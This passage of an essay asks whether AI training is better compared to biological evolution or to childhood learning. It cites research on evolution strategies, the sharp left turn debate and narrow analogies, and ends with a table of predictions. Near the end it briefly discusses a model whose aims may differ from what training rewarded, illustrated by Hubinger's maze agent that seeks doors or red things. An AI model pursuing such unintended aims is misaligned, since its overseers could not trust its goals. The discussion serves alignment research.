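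The type of feedback can also affect what a model keeps. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies, the family of methods that Qiu and colleagues used, with GRPO, a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The two reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies also moved the parameters in random directions unrelated to the task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies made larger updates than GRPO, spread them over more parameters, and caused models to lose earlier abilities. The papers differ on how much this matters, since the first found that evolution strategies did as well as GRPO or better even when a model learned four tasks in a row. Still, the results show that two methods can produce similar test scores while changing the model in different ways.

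A more general approach looks for one formula behind all learning. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) writes a change in any learner as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force *f* pushes towards better performance, the metric *M* sets how far each trait moves in response, *b* is a bias and *ξ* is noise. Natural selection and gradient descent fit this form, but so do Bayesian updating, which psychologists often use to model human learning, and Newton's method for solving equations. Because the formula covers all of them, we can't use it to decide whether training is more like evolution or more like childhood.

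Other features of training favour the comparison with evolution. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training may be closer to a simulation of evolution than to an adult's learning, because engineers usually start from random parameters. The case for evolution over an infant's learning is less clear, because the paper also stresses how much infancy contributes.

*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* uses much the same mapping as Buckman, with one conversation as a lifetime. On this view, a chatbot's knowledge of Abraham Lincoln is like a child's reflex to pull its hand away from a hot oven. The chatbot "learns" only what the user tells it.

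The essay's author later withdrew most of this argument. A commenter had argued that about 99.9 percent of what people know comes from their own lives, whereas a conversation adds very little to what a model learned in training. The author also decided that the essay had overlooked how much children learn from things other than words, but still doubted that the genome's small size proves much.

Karpathy's distinction between circuits and facts suggests that training does part of what evolution did and part of what childhood does. Whether to compare training to evolution or to childhood therefore depends on the particular lesson being drawn and which features produced it. For example, it matters that training starts from random parameters if the lesson is that newborns learn quickly. If the lesson is instead that parents can correct a child's lie the same day, it matters that training can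 respond to individual answers.

### How narrow an analogy should be

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope proposes that if we understand the mechanism behind something that happened in evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we shouldn't cite evolution at all, even as an illustration.

Pope applies the rule to the mismatch between what people want and what evolution selected for. People alive today learned in the modern world, so Pope treats ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs. On this view, comparing them gives no direct evidence about how one trained model handles new situations. This is a good objection to the common description of humans as trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in a modern one, but it is weaker for models that keep learning after release. The rule also depends on knowing the mechanism, and Kulveit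 disputes that we know it for the human jump.

Byrnes gives the analogy a little more credit. He accepts that evolution can prove that something is possible, but he thinks it differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions. He replaces the analogy with a story about a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and drives such as hunger and a taste for sugar, tests the design in Africa and goes away. When Ev returns today, humans have soft drinks, video games and birth control.

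In the story of Ev, the humans surprise their designer even though evolution plays no part. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, the danger comes from loose supervision of the learning, not necessarily from a cycle of generations. If so, engineers have some reason for hope, because they can check on a model far more often than Ev checked on the humans. Byrnes is less hopeful about systems that keep inventing new options for themselves.

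In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against broad biological analogies. They write that someone in early 2023 might have ranked language models at the stage of a small mammal, a lizard or an insect, and explained their fluent English as a specialised skill, like a bee's ability to build a hive. They consider this a stretch at best, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. Counting operations leads to the same kind of ranking. For example, Cotra's figures put AlphaStar level with the first jellyfish-like animals.

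They do accept specific, narrow analogies. For example, they compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their earlier lives but not what someone told them yesterday. The comparison is useful because it identifies one feature, parameters that stay fixed after training, and predicts one consequence. It stops applying once a product can look up earlier conversations.

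This caution seems right for predictions, but analogies can still help people decide what to test. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate their warning about mismatched aims, and researchers can test for a mismatch whether or not training resembles evolution.

### Which predictions need a number

| Prediction | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| How much a training run costs | Quantity (operations) |
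| When developers run short of new text | Quantity (tokens) |
| How far training overrides an initial expectation | Quantity, relative to the strength of the expectation |
| Whether in-context learning forms and lasts | Quantity and the kind of text |
| Whether a developer can correct one particular kind of answer | Structure (what feedback training uses) |
| Whether the next model inherits what this one learned | Structure (what developers keep) |
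| Whether progress will jump once learners pass on what they know | Both (how much learning is lost, and whether successors can build on it) |
| Whether a model's aims match what its training rewarded | Mostly structure |

The last prediction matters most for AI risk. Quantity has some bearing on it, because a model may need a large amount of training before it has anything worth calling an aim. But to find out whether the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' example seeks doors or red things, a developer has to change the mazes, because even a billion more mazes with red doors would not reveal the answer.
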